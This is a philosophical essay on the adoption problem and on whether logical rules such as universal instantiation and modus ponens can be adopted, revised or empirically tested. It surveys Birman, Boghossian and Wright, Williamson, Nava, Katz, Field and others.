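The philosopher Romina Birman, formerly Padró, named this the adoption problem in her 2015 dissertation. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (2023), she describes adoption as having two phases. A person first accepts a statement of a rule and then, because she has accepted it, develops a practice of inferring by it.

Birman's example is Harry, who has never instantiated anything. He believes that all the animals in the film *Madagascar* talk and that Alex the lion is one of them, but he doesn't conclude that Alex talks. We tell him the principle about universal statements, and he accepts it. To get any use out of it, he would have to reason like this:

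- Every universal statement implies each of its instances.
- "All the animals in the film talk" is a universal statement.
- So "All the animals in the film talk" implies each of its instances.

This is the same kind of step as the one about Alex, except that it applies a general claim to a sentence instead of a lion. Harry can't take it. The argument runs as follows:

1. To adopt a rule, a person must at first be unable to reason by it, and must then begin to do so because she has accepted a statement of it.
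2. Accepting the statement can lead her to reason by the rule only if she infers from the statement what it allows in the case at hand.
3. When the rule is universal instantiation, that inference is itself an instantiation.
4. So someone who cannot yet instantiate cannot adopt universal instantiation.
5. Someone who can already instantiate has nothing to adopt.
6. So nobody can adopt universal instantiation.

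Modus ponens faces the same difficulty. Any statement of it has the form "if you have premises like these, you may infer a conclusion like this", and to apply that to a case we have to infer the second half of an "if" statement from the statement and its first half. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil 2025) presents the argument as four claims that cannot all be true. Three of them correspond roughly to the first three premises, and the fourth is that people can rationally adopt any rule. Anyone who wants to keep the fourth must reject one of the others.

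The dispute is about whether Harry could start instantiating for a reason. Nobody denies that a blow to the head could make him start. Birman does not count training as adoption either, even for someone who accepts the principle, because she thinks that to adopt the rule, Harry must have his acceptance of the principle as his "sole reason and explanation" for inferring as he does.

Boghossian and Wright point out that the argument threatens the revision thesis much more directly than the confirmation thesis. Someone who revises her logic on empirical grounds has to identify the faulty rule and, usually, state a replacement, which is supposed to guide her new practice. If nobody can take up a basic rule by following a statement of it, some revisions are impossible. The confirmation thesis is safer because it concerns what now justifies the habit of instantiating, not how people acquired it.

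Birman thinks the problem reaches well beyond Quine and Putnam, because it casts doubt on whether logical principles have any fundamental role in how people infer. It should also worry apriorists who explain our habit of instantiating by saying that we see, by reason alone, that the principle is valid. If Harry had that insight, he would be no better able to instantiate than he was when he took our word for the principle.

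### Hiring a coach

In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) answer that Birman asks more of logic than anyone asks of other skills. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, such as knowing that bishops move diagonally, from procedural knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Devitt and Roberts count skill at inferring as procedural knowledge. An old mechanical calculator adds by rules that are built into its mechanism but not stated anywhere inside it, and they think human inference probably works in a similar way. On their account, our ancestors were instantiating millions of years before any logician stated a principle about it.

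A statement can still help someone acquire a skill. A high jumper learning the Fosbury flop starts with instructions about her run-up, her take-off and the arch of her back. She follows them repeatedly until she no longer needs them, and she may eventually forget them. If Harry could learn to instantiate in this way, premise 2 would be false, because the principle would start his training without serving as a premise in his reasoning.

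Devitt and Roberts first considered whether Harry could train himself, and found that he can't. He would need an instruction like this one:

*If I want to know about a certain thing, and I believe that it is F and that all Fs are G, then infer that it is G.*

To follow the instruction in the case of Alex, Harry must apply a general conditional to one particular lion, which takes something very close to both instantiation and modus ponens. If he shortened the instruction to "infer an instance of something universal that you believe", he would practise drawing conclusions about arbitrary animals at arbitrary moments, but would still draw none when he wanted to know whether Alex talks.

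Harry can, however, hire a coach. The coach waits until Harry believes that all the animals in the film talk, believes that Alex is one of them, and wonders about Alex. Then the coach tells him to infer that Alex talks, and Harry does. They go through many more examples until Harry makes such inferences unprompted. Devitt and Roberts count this as adoption because accepting the principle led Harry to hire the coach.

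An obvious objection is that the coach alone produces the habit, since he could have produced it in a pupil who thought the principle was false but did as he was told. Devitt and Roberts reply that learning any skill is largely a causal process which we rationally decide to begin, and that if we exclude training, nobody can learn the Fosbury flop from a principle either. This reply seems enough for an empiricist, because the revision thesis requires only that evidence could give someone a good reason to change how she reasons. It doesn't matter much whether the change then comes about through instruction or drill. But if Harry's reason for hiring the coach is that everyone who learns to instantiate makes better predictions, he can't yet apply that to himself. Somebody would have to tell him that *he* would make better predictions.

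This account also explains how revising a logical law could change anyone's practice, which Quine left unexplained. Devitt and Roberts agree with Kripke that the principle of instantiation yields no predictions of its own. They think it affects a person's other beliefs only by causing her to infer differently, and that experience bears on it just as indirectly. So they grant that logical laws differ from other statements in the system, but doubt that the difference is "in principle".

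### Accepting a logic by changing habits

Williamson reserves the word "adopt" for whatever Kripke showed to be impossible. He argues that people can *accept* a logic as they accept a theory in physics, and he begins by asking what accepting a theory involves. One of his examples is the conspiracy theory of history, which holds that historical events result from conspiracies. Its adherents allow exceptions, so the theory implies hardly anything about any particular event. Accepting it largely means being disposed to look for a conspiracy behind any event that comes up, and to believe in the one you find. Someone who repeats the slogan but never explains anything by a conspiracy has barely accepted the theory.

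Williamson thinks that people often accept logical and mathematical principles defeasibly, meaning that they are disposed to use them but override that disposition when something about the case looks wrong. Many mathematicians assume that a set exists whenever they need one, although they vaguely know about Russell's paradox and would avoid a set that looked odd. Williamson himself is disposed to use universal instantiation, but he hesitates to infer "Satan is self-identical" from "everything is self-identical" because he doesn't believe in devils. He has no exact rule for when to hesitate.

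Such dispositions can change for good reasons. A child notices that any number divided by itself is 1, and that 0 divided by any number is 0. One day she works out 0/0 both ways and gets 0 = 1. At first she has to stop herself from dividing by 0, but later she isn't tempted. Another pupil learns mathematical induction, the rule that a property belongs to every natural number if 0 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. He doesn't find this compelling, but he trusts his teacher, uses the rule in exercises, and comes to reason by it with confidence.

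The second pupil does nearly everything that Birman thinks Harry can't do. He accepts a statement of an unfamiliar rule and comes to reason by it. But he could already instantiate, and he had to do so to apply the rule to his first exercise. Williamson relies on people's ability to imitate to explain how they could take up instantiation itself. A free logician, who instantiates only with names that stand for something, might get tired of the complications and return to her old way of reasoning by imitating her earlier self. Imitation explains how people can change their reasoning without deriving the change from verbal instructions. This is compatible with Birman's conclusion, because she denied only that the instructions alone could produce the change.

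Intuitionists are the best real example of people who seem to have changed their logic. Kripke rejected the claim that they had adopted an alternative to classical logic, and Williamson reports that Kripke had some sympathy for the view that they use "or" and "not" in a different sense. Williamson thinks they really have changed how they reason. He imagines a philosopher called Phil who decides that nobody can verify "P or Q" without verifying P or verifying Q. Phil concludes that he shouldn't assume excluded middle, trains himself out of using it, and imitates intuitionistic proofs. Some of his quick, automatic reasoning may remain classical, just as a physicist's gut expectations about moving objects may remain Aristotelian. But when Phil reflects, he no longer reasons as he used to.

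Real intuitionists have gone further than Phil. They use only intuitionistic logic even when working out what follows from what in intuitionistic logic, and they get different results from classical mathematicians who study the same system. Williamson contrasts them with defenders of many-valued logics, who often reject excluded middle for vague statements but use it, with little justification, to calculate which laws their own logic contains. It would be strange to deny that the intuitionists have changed their logic, but they aren't counterexamples to Birman's conclusion, because they gave up a law and could instantiate all along.

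Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue in *How to Adopt a Logic* that some revisions of logic escape the adoption problem and that no significant case of revision falls under it. Nearly all the proposals that philosophers debate would drop or restrict a rule that people already use. Adding a rule does not always raise the problem either. An intuitionist who returns to classical logic accepts that "P or not P" holds for every statement P, and she can apply this to a statement about the digits of π because she never stopped using universal instantiation. The problem arises only for rules that we need in order to apply a statement of a rule, and no reformer proposes introducing those to people who lack them.

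That makes Harry's case much less important in practice. But the revision thesis is about every rule, so it still matters whether instantiation is an exception.

### What Harry means by "all"

Boghossian and Wright reject the original argument, although they oppose Quine. They think it depends on two assumptions that an empiricist can resist.

One is premise 2, which says that a statement of a rule can guide Harry only if he infers from it. Suppose that all inferring is rule-following, and that to follow a rule we always have to infer from it what to do. Then every inference needs another inference before it, and nobody could ever finish one. Anyone who thinks that people can adopt rules of inference must therefore allow that we follow some rules without inferring from them. For example, a tennis player may decide before a match to come to the net after his first serves and stay back after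 his second serves, and he can act on this decision all afternoon without stopping to work out what it requires. If a rule of inference can guide Harry in this way, he doesn't need to instantiate it first.

The other assumption is that Harry must already have been able to instantiate before he heard the principle, since he has to instantiate it in order to apply it. Perhaps hearing the principle could instead make him start instantiating all universal statements at once, including the principle itself. Boghossian and Wright complain that nobody had argued against this possibility. It is harder to picture than the case of the tennis player, because it is unclear how a principle that Harry can't yet apply could guide him in applying it, rather than merely cause him to do so.

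They then offer a different argument that needs neither assumption. A statement can guide Harry only as he understands it. He grasps "all" well enough to look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but his understanding of the word doesn't commit him to any conclusion about a particular biscuit. Boghossian and Wright admit that this is an "extremely bizarre conceptual state", but they think it is intelligible. Suppose we now tell him that from *any* statement of the form "all Fs are G" he may infer *each* of its instances. These words are general in the same way as "all", so he will understand them in his usual thin sense, which commits him to nothing about ravens or lions. If he does start instantiating when he hears them, they have somehow triggered a change in what he means by "all", but they haven't taught him the rule.

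Alternatively, Harry's understanding of "all" may have included instantiation from the start without his noticing. Boghossian and Wright compare him to someone who realises for the first time that if one town is downstream of a second, and the second is downstream of a third, then the first is downstream of the third. She has learned something about a concept she already had. Harry would likewise be recognising an existing commitment. He would not be adopting a rule, by which Boghossian and Wright mean taking it up freely because it seems an independently good idea.

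They extend the argument to every logical word we have to use to state its own rules. We could avoid "all" by replacing "everything is F" with "there isn't something that is not F", but the same problem would arise for "not" and "something".

Two replies accept much of this but make it less troubling. Devitt and Roberts say that if Harry understands "all" in the thin sense, he accepts a weaker principle than the one we meant, but a coach can still train him. Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, argues that Harry's trouble is that he lacks the concepts needed to understand the principle, and that people can acquire logical concepts by immersion in an activity. On both accounts, Harry can learn to instantiate, but only through practice.

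Fairbank and Hlobil point out a reason for empiricists to be careful with this diagnosis. If part of understanding "all" is being ready to instantiate, it is hard to see how people could change their basic beliefs about instantiation without changing what they mean by "all". Rival logicians would then not really disagree. Quine came to accept something like this conclusion, but Williamson could not accept it.

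### Learning from a restricted rule

In *Adopting an Inference Rule*, Nava (2025) argues that a person can adopt a new rule even if statements guide us by way of inference. He holds that adoption takes time, and that a person doesn't use the new rule while she is learning it. For example, Irene is learning chess and wonders whether her knight can go from b3 to c5. She recalls that a knight may move two squares in one direction and one square at right angles, as long as the landing square is empty. She notes that c5 is empty, two squares up and one across, and concludes that the move is legal. At this stage she is using instantiation and modus ponens to get the results that the knight rule would give her. She starts using the knight rule itself only when, after enough games, she can see in a single step where the knight can go.

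If all learning from stated rules works like this, the adoption problem threatens some real proposals. Someone who gave up instantiation or modus ponens could no longer learn new rules from statements of them, which would be a serious handicap. Free logicians restrict instantiation, and some philosophers restrict modus ponens in response to paradoxes. So Cohnitz and Nicolai's point that reformers mostly drop rules doesn't settle whether the problem affects them.

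Nava's answer is that a restricted rule is enough to learn with, and can even be enough to recover the unrestricted one. Suppose Irene is a free logician, so she won't apply "everything is F" to Pegasus, the winged horse, because there is no such horse. Then she is persuaded that the restriction was a mistake. She accepts that, for every universal statement and every name, if the statement is true then so is the sentence that applies it to that name. She can now reason as follows:

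1. Everything is identical with itself.
2. So "Everything is identical with itself" is true.
3. If "Everything is identical with itself" is true, then "Pegasus is identical with itself" is true.
4. So "Pegasus is identical with itself" is true.
5. So Pegasus is identical with itself.

She gets line 3 by applying the new principle to the *word* "Pegasus". Her restricted rule allows this because the word exists, even though the horse does not. Line 4 follows by modus ponens, and she drops the quotation marks to get line 5. If she does the same with "Zeus" and "Sherlock Holmes", she will eventually go straight from line 1 to line 5.

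This is a good reply to Boghossian and Wright's argument in its general form. They said that a statement containing "all" can guide people only towards the practice that their present understanding of "all" supports. Irene understands the principle in her old, restricted sense, but it leads her to inferences that her old rule forbade. Nava also thinks their argument covers fewer words than they suppose. We can state the rules for "not", for example, without using the word, as in "if a statement and its negation are both true, then every statement is true".

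The reply doesn't help Harry, who has no restricted version of the rule to start from, and Nava doesn't claim that it does. He thinks cases like Harry's are irrelevant, because a reasonable anti-exceptionalist is talking about people who can already theorise, and such people can instantiate to some extent. That is a fair account of what most current empiricists hold. On this view, a person can revise her logic only if she keeps enough of it to learn with. Quine would probably have accepted that limit, since he compared revising our beliefs to rebuilding a ship at sea.

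### Whether success in science could justify instantiation

Boghossian and Wright think their argument about "all", unlike the original one, also counts against the confirmation thesis. They consider two ways Harry might understand "all". If instantiation is already part of what he means by the word, he has a justification for it as soon as he thinks about it, just as he would for the principle about towns on a river. This justification doesn't come from the success of any theory, so the confirmation thesis is false in his case.

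If instantiation isn't part of what the person means by "all", he could be justified in instantiating only by learning that it works. But he can't learn this by accepting the principle and waiting for results, because he won't apply it in a way that produces any. We also can't tell him about the benefits, because we would have to describe the practice using "all" in a sense he doesn't grasp.

The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. It shows at most that Harry can't get an empirical reason *before* he starts to instantiate. If his coach trains him anyway, he may find a year later that he has lost fewer bets, missed fewer trains and correctly predicted the colour of many ravens. That looks like evidence for his new habit, even though he has to rely on the habit when he weighs it. Most of us are like the trained Harry. We instantiated long before we could ask whether we should,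 and an empiricist can say that our record since then is our justification.

Boghossian and Wright would probably answer that the trained Harry now understands "all" as we do, and so has the other kind of justification as well. This answer depends on whether understanding a word can justify an inference. An empiricist may deny that it can, on the grounds that Harry's concept explains why he finds it natural to instantiate, but a concept might make a bad inference feel just as natural. Boghossian and Wright reply that "all" is plainly a legitimate concept, and that we can hardly think without it or something very like it.

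She may also grant that the inference belongs to the concept but ask whether the concept is the best one to use. Perhaps Euclid's axioms are true just because of what Euclid meant by "line", and the axioms of non-Euclidean geometry are true just because "line" means something different there. Physicists still had to find out which kind of line to use in describing space. Similarly, science might show that we would do better with a different "all". Boghossian and Wright doubt the comparison. A geometer can study a structure and leave open whether physical space has it, but they don't see how pure logic would differ from applied logic in a corresponding way. Someone who thinks with the classical "not" will infer P from "not not P" whatever she is thinking about.

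Logic has no obvious counterpart to measuring a triangle. The empiricist's question still makes sense, because free logicians and their opponents argue about which version of universal instantiation serves us better. But their arguments are mostly about names and existence, and it isn't clear what an experiment could add.

### Giving up instantiation

The revision thesis is about giving up a rule rather than adopting one, and Boghossian and Wright argue that instantiation resists being given up too. In their example, Harry has grown up and instantiates like everyone else, but his scientific theory keeps running into trouble. He gathers evidence that the trouble would go away if he stopped instantiating altogether. But to follow a general policy of not instantiating, he has to apply it to the inference he is about to make, which means instantiating. They conclude that he can't make coherent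 sense of what he does under this policy.

This is hard to reconcile with their own tennis player, who acts on a general decision without inferring anything from it. Harry could presumably resolve to stop instantiating and then stop. Afterwards, he could not explain any particular silence as an application of his policy, because that would require reasoning from the general policy to the case. Boghossian and Wright may mean only this when they say that he couldn't "rationalise" his actions, and it is a real limitation, though a smaller one than being unable to stop.

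They see a subtler difficulty in merely restricting the rule. A free logician's rule is that *whenever* a name stands for something, we may apply a universal statement to it. This restricted rule is itself general, so anyone who applies it to a case seems to be instantiating without restriction. Nava replies by explaining how people lose a habit. Irene goes on instantiating as before, but she checks each inference afterwards and rejects it if the name was empty. In time she stops making the inferences she would have to reject. Applying her policy to an inference she has just made is also an instantiation, but she means to keep that one because the inference exists.

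Everyone in this debate agrees that a person who gave up every instance of the rule could not go on reasoning much as before. They disagree about how much must stay. Boghossian and Wright hold that some unrestricted form of instantiation will survive any number of restrictions. Nava holds that no particular form is indispensable, because people learn a rule from finitely many examples, and any set of examples will do if it is large and varied enough. Free logicians have already given up universal instantiation in the sense that they no longer accept all its instances, though not because of an experiment. A coach or a surgeon might get a person to stop instantiating at all, but if she had asked for this, she could no longer apply her general reasons for it to her own case.

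## Modus ponens: whether a rule can be tested by reasoning that relies on it

To test a theory, physicists need logic to work out what it predicts. The physicist with the copper rod used universal instantiation and modus ponens to predict that it would lengthen when she heated it, but the gauge showed no change. Quine thought that she could, in principle, respond by giving up modus ponens. Wright has argued since 1986 that experience can't test logic in this way, because nothing counts as a failed prediction until she has the right to judge that the theory predicted it.

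### The eye chart and the ship

Wright thinks that scientists rely on judgements about what follows from what to interpret the result of every experiment, so the result can't also test those judgements. He compares them to the chart in an eye test, which he uses to explain a remark of Ludwig Wittgenstein's: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." If a man reads an E as an F, the optometrist learns something about his eyes, but only because she takes it for granted that the letter is an E. She can't use the same answer to find out whether she has the right chart.

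Empiricists usually reply with a comparison from Otto Neurath, another member of the Vienna Circle. Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. The optometrist can likewise check her chart on another day, perhaps by asking a colleague with good eyesight to read it. On this view, physicists could test a judgement about what follows from what in a separate experiment that relies on other judgements of the same kind.

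Wright answers by asking what the physicist needs to know at the moment when the gauge fails to move. Let J be the judgement that her theory implies that this rod will lengthen if she heats it. Applied to her case, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. The reading conflicts with the theory only if J is true, so she needs to know J before she has a reason to revise anything.
2. If the confirmation thesis is true, she can know J only through the part it has played in successful science.
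3. J concerns a new prediction, and nobody has made this judgement before.
4. So if the confirmation thesis is true, she doesn't know J and has no reason to revise anything.

The same would hold for every new prediction. Scientists could then never improve a theory by testing it, and the rules of logic could not be justified by passing their tests.

An empiricist might say that the principle that a universal statement implies each of its instances has a long record of success, and that J is just an instance of it. Wright replies that the judgement that J is an instance of this principle is also new. In practice the physicist accepts J because she has reasoned her way to it, so her right to J depends on the rules she used. These are the rules for "if" and "all", and the empiricist was supposed to explain what justifies them.

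The empiricist does better to compare reasoning to a thermometer. If a thermometer has been right for years, we have reason to trust today's reading without checking it. The physicist's habit of drawing consequences also has a long record, which could give us reason to trust J. This explains how we could trust J even though it is new, but not how anyone established the record. We can check a thermometer against other thermometers, but to check a habit of inferring we have to judge which predictions followed from which theories, and we use the habit to make that judgment. A holist can accept this and say that the habit and the theories are justified together. She then has to give up the idea that we could start with no justification for logic and build it up one test at a time.

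*A New Revisability Paradox* (Elstein 2007) describes another part of the 1986 version of the argument as a threat to empiricism itself. If the physicist may always revise her logic, she may always decide that her prediction that a rod would lengthen is compatible with its not having lengthened. No experience would then conflict with any theory. Arif Ahmed replied that a holist can let people revise a rule on some occasions without letting them do it on every occasion. But Elstein points out that the holist then needs a second rule to determine which occasions allow revision, and a third to prevent people from revising the second whenever it is inconvenient. The regress stops only if some rule applies to itself.

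### A case against modus ponens

Suppose the physicist does accept that she has a problem. Her experiments have failed for months, she has ruled out every other explanation she can think of, and she now suspects modus ponens. She reasons as follows:

1. If every copper rod lengthens when heated and this is a heated copper rod, then this rod has lengthened.
2. Every copper rod lengthens when heated, and this is a heated copper rod.
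3. So this rod has lengthened.
4. But it hasn't.
5. So something I relied on is wrong, and it is modus ponens.

She got line 3 by modus ponens. If line 5 is right, she had no good reason to accept line 3, and without line 3 there is no conflict with the gauge.

She can try to avoid this by saying that she doesn't have to believe line 3, because she is only claiming that a person who reasons by modus ponens will reach it from the theory. That is a claim about what follows from what in a certain logic. Boghossian and Wright observe that such claims can be hard to verify, and that she will have to reason about the logic to verify this one. She will use modus ponens again, thinking something like "if the premises have this form, the rule allows this conclusion; they do have this form; so it allows this conclusion". She has to rely on the rule to justify distrusting it, which, they say, makes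 it "an unreliable witness to its own unreliability".

The physicist's argument looks like an ordinary proof by contradiction, except that one of the rules used to derive the contradiction is itself in doubt. A mathematician who wants to show that √2 is irrational supposes that it is a fraction, derives a contradiction, and rejects the supposition. She can do this because she has no doubts about the rules she used.

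Joshua Schechter objected that we can learn from a witness that he is unreliable without trusting him. Suppose Fred says under oath, "I am unreliable." Either he is unreliable, or he is reliable and what he says is true, in which case he is also unreliable. So we can conclude that he is unreliable without deciding whether to believe him. The same reasoning would apply to modus ponens. Either it is invalid, or it is valid, in which case the derivation is good and shows that something is wrong with modus ponens.

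Boghossian and Wright reply that the comparison ignores holism. Fred's statement is about Fred alone, but the physicist's derivation also depends on her theory and her assumptions about the rod's composition and the gauge's state. If modus ponens is valid, the derivation shows that the theory or one of those assumptions is wrong. So she can't say that if modus ponens is valid, there is something wrong with it.

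This is a good reply as long as the theory, the metal or the gauge could still be at fault. If the physicist were certain of all three, the validity of modus ponens would imply something she knew to be false, and Schechter's reasoning would work. It is hard to imagine anyone being surer of all this than of modus ponens, though the revision thesis implies that it could happen. Even then, she would reach her verdict by reasoning from two "if" statements, and if she no longer trusts modus ponens, it isn't obvious that she should trust that reasoning either.

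### Turning rules into premises

The physicist's difficulty arises only when she can't state her problem without using the rule she suspects. For most rules she can avoid this, because logicians can replace a rule with an axiom, a statement they add to the premises. Older textbooks worked mostly with axioms and used very few rules. Boghossian and Wright give the example of reasoning by cases, but disjunctive syllogism is simpler. In its place we can assume every statement of the form

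(P or Q) → (not P → Q).

Suppose we believe that a sample is copper or brass, and that it isn't copper. We state disjunctive syllogism as the axiom "if it is copper or brass, then if it isn't copper, it is brass", and apply modus ponens twice to conclude that the sample is brass. If it turns out not to be brass, we can blame the axiom or our beliefs about the sample. We used only modus ponens to reach the false conclusion, so doubts about disjunctive syllogism don't undermine our reasons for thinking that at least one premise is false.

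Physicists could treat the distributive law in the same way. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that Putnam's proposal was incoherent, whatever else was wrong with it. It also doesn't protect excluded middle, which is already a statement rather than a rule.

Modus ponens itself can't be replaced like this. The corresponding axiom would be

P → ((P → Q) → Q).

To get "Q" from "P", "P → Q" and the axiom "P → ((P → Q) → Q)", we first apply modus ponens to "P" and the axiom, which gives "(P → Q) → Q". Then we apply it to that result and "P → Q". This uses the rule twice, whereas we need it only once without the axiom. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles likewise adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows, and then needs a further inference to use that premise.

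Universal instantiation is in a similar position. An axiom like the one for disjunctive syllogism is a pattern with infinitely many instances, and we have to substitute particular statements for "P" and "Q" before we can use it. Boghossian and Wright think this substitution amounts to a special case of instantiation. They conclude that these two kinds of reasoning, which they call detachment and instantiation, can't be "challenged outright and in full generality by experience". That would refute the revision thesis, because that thesis covers every logical rule.

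### Restrictions and policies

An empiricist might restrict modus ponens instead of abandoning it. The philosopher Vann McGee described apparent counterexamples to the rule in which one "if" statement contains another. An empiricist persuaded by them could stop applying the rule to these nested statements and keep it for simple ones. If she used only simple "if" statements to show that the unrestricted rule had led her to a false conclusion, her evidence would not depend on the part of the rule she was giving up.

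Boghossian and Wright allow for this, but they leave it to their opponents to find a plausible example in which the pressure comes from experience. They add that detachment, like instantiation, stays general at some level however we restrict it. If the restricted rule also requires P to meet some condition C, we still apply that rule without exception whenever all its premises hold.

A referee for their paper suggested a way around this that follows Neurath closely. The sailors must always stand on some plank, but it need not always be the same one. Similarly, people might have to keep some rule fixed during each revision, yet a long enough series of revisions could gradually eliminate any particular rule. Boghossian and Wright reject this too, because some general form of the rule would always survive. They may well be right, but what survives might be only a kind of rule, and everyone might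 one day have stopped using modus ponens in its present form. That would satisfy a modest empiricist, but not one who wanted to say that the standing of "if" reasoning in general depends on how well science is going.

Modus ponens and instantiation are also needed to explain why a revision was reasonable. Empiricists presumably think that some responses to a failed prediction are better than others, and that people can state some principles for choosing between them. Quine's preference for disturbing our beliefs as little as possible is an example. Wright expects these principles to have the form "whenever such a situation arises, revise in such a way". To defend a particular revision, someone has to apply the general principle to her own situation, which takes instantiation, and then draw the conclusion, which takes modus ponens. She also has to show that there was an inconsistency to remove,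 which probably requires some version of proof by contradiction. She may not have thought of these principles while revising her beliefs, but Wright requires only that she could use them afterwards to justify the revision.

Boghossian and Wright admit that none of this explains how anyone knows that modus ponens is valid, and Wright says that his results do rationalism "no direct favors". A man who owns one clock and has no other way of telling the time will never catch it being wrong, but that is no reason to think it is right. Similarly, if the physicist can't coherently build a case against modus ponens, that tells us something about her situation but doesn't explain what justifies her in using the rule.

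Relying on the rule also weakens evidence in its favour. An empiricist who cites the success of science as evidence for modus ponens has used modus ponens to derive the predictions that succeeded. This isn't self-defeating, as the physicist's case was, but it adds little support for the rule. Boghossian made this point in 2000, in a passage that Oxton quotes in *Skeptics and Unruly Connectives* (2018). He asked how reasoning that uses a rule could give us empirical grounds for it if such reasoning can't give us a priori grounds. An empiricist who accepts this kind of circular support can hardly object when apriorists use it too.

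### Whether Quine's principles apply to themselves

The American philosopher Jerrold Katz argued in 1998 that Quine's position contradicts itself, because it makes its own principles both revisable and unrevisable. Resnik and Orlandi (2003), in *Holistic Realism*, report the three principles that Katz attributed to Quine:

- Noncontradiction: we must revise our beliefs when they contradict each other.
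- Universal revisability: we may revise any of them.
- Simplicity: we should choose the revision that gives the simplest result.

Katz assumed that every argument for revising a belief has all three among its premises. Suppose someone argues from them, together with her other beliefs, that noncontradiction is false. Her conclusion contradicts one of her premises, so the premises and conclusion can't all be true, and the argument is unsound. She "saws off the limb on which the argument rests". But according to universal revisability, noncontradiction must be revisable too.

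Katz was wrong to think that such an argument is always worthless. Suppose that universal revisability, together with some of our other beliefs, implies that universal revisability is false. Then we can suppose it is true, derive its denial, and conclude from our other beliefs that it is false, as in any ordinary proof by contradiction. Elstein notes that this kind of proof won't help anyone revise the principle of noncontradiction, because it relies on that principle. Resnik and Orlandi suggest that an argument for revising a principle only needs to conclude that we should stop believing it, which could be so even if the principle is true. Elstein finds this unconvincing, because good evidence that we should reject a statement is also evidence that it is false, or at least less likely to be true.

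Mark Colyvan, whose 2006 reply Elstein discusses, thought it was enough for a person to be able to defend her beliefs after revising them. Such a defense is easy, since every statement follows from itself. He compared the rejection of universal revisability to a democratic vote for dictatorship, which is unwise but not paradoxical. Elstein thinks the change itself also needs a justification, which the person can often give. She can say that her old beliefs led to a contradiction that they also ruled out, that her new ones don't, and that nothing in the new ones rules out the change.

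Elstein then says this defence fails for the belief that *some* beliefs are revisable in the light of experience. Suppose an experience persuades someone that this belief is false. She now thinks that no experience gives anyone a reason to change their mind, so she must think that she had no reason to change hers. Elstein compares this to claiming that a dictatorship is legitimate only because people voted for it. If votes make a government legitimate, a government that abolishes them isn't legitimate, and if they don't, the vote can't have made the dictatorship legitimate. He concludes that nobody could rationally revise this belief, and hence that universal revisability is false.

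Elstein's argument seems to refute Quine's slogan that "no statement is immune to revision", if the slogan is taken literally. It has less force against an empiricist about logic, because "some beliefs are revisable" isn't a law of logic. The empiricist could follow Resnik and Orlandi, who propose limiting the slogan to the statements of science, including logic and mathematics, and exempting normative claims about how we ought to revise our beliefs. Elstein warns that this may help the empiricist's opponents. They could say that calling "all vixens are female" analytic also makes a normative claim, by expressing a commitment never to give that sentence up. They would then have an answer to Quine's complaint that nobody can define "analytic".

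In *Katz's Revisability Paradox Dissolved*, Tamminga and Verhaegh reject Katz's assumption that the principles are premises. They represent Quine's view with Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's formal system. In this system, a person's beliefs form a set that contains everything that follows from them, and a ranking of the beliefs determines which ones she gives up first. Adding the sentence "this set contains no contradictions" to such a set would not keep contradictions out. The principles describe how the method works, so they don't need to be among the beliefs to which someone applies it. Tamminga and Verhaegh compare this point to Carroll's.

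In this system, the laws of classical logic follow from any beliefs, so the empiricist cannot remove just one of them. If she deletes "P or not P", it still follows from the beliefs that remain. She can get rid of it only by changing the logic that the method uses to work out consequences. Tamminga and Verhaegh argue that Quine came to a similar view. In 1951 he had treated logical laws as further statements of the system. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he exempted logical truths from blame for a failed prediction because they add nothing to what the other statements imply. Tamminga and Verhaegh think he could still allow people to change the underlying logic. But he would then need to explain how a failed prediction could give anyone a reason to replace the logic used to derive it, which is the same difficulty the physicist had with modus ponens.

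### Field on evidence and default reasonableness

Hartry Field came to a similar conclusion by studying what happens when someone tries to state the rules for weighing evidence. Jennifer Fisher, whose dissertation *Revising Logic* is a reply to him, explains his argument with a rule about ravens. A person who has seen *s* ravens, of which *r* were black, should believe that the next one will be black to degree

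(r + b) / (s + c),

where *b* and *c* reflect how she was inclined to judge before she saw any. Let *b* be 1 and *c* be 2. After ten black ravens, her confidence is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If the eleventh raven is white, it falls to 11/13, or about 85 per cent. The white raven has lowered her confidence in what colour the next one will be, but it hasn't given her any reason to doubt the rule, since she used the rule to work out how to respond to it. Whatever ravens she sees, the rule already covers them.

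Observations might still lead her to change the rule. After some bad experiences, she might care more about avoiding errors and choose a more cautious rule. Or she might happen to think of one that appeals to her more. Field agrees that this can happen but denies that she has found evidence against the old rule. If she later counts her observations as evidence against it, she does so because she has already switched to a rule under which they are evidence.

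Deductive rules need a different argument, because modus ponens doesn't determine in advance how to respond to new evidence. Field argues that every serious attempt he knows of to state how evidence supports theories has a logic built into it. The standard probability calculus gives every law of classical logic a probability of 1. Another approach judges a theory by the predictions that follow from it, but what follows depends on the logic used, and Field thinks that this logic is "bound to favor" theories based on it. Someone could use a weaker method containing only the rules that rival logicians share, but she would still be treating those rules as immune to evidence.

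The argument depends on nobody having found a method that works differently, so a new method could overturn it. That may be why Field later conceded, in a remark Bergström quotes, that we can't completely rule out revising logic. The argument is still stronger than it may look, because anyone who wants to show that some evidence counts against modus ponens has to say how evidence bears on rules, and it is hard to see how they could do this without saying what follows from what.

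If no evidence supports or threatens these rules, something else must make it reasonable to use them. Field argues that they are reasonable by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* describes this as the idea that a person can reasonably accept something without evidence from either the senses or rational insight. Warenski explains that this idea is attractive because many philosophers doubt that anyone can justify the most basic rules without using them. If a rule needed such an independent justification to be a priori, there might be no a priori rules. She suggests calling a rule a priori if we are reasonable in accepting it whatever our experience has been and no experience could overturn it, even if we have no full justification for it.

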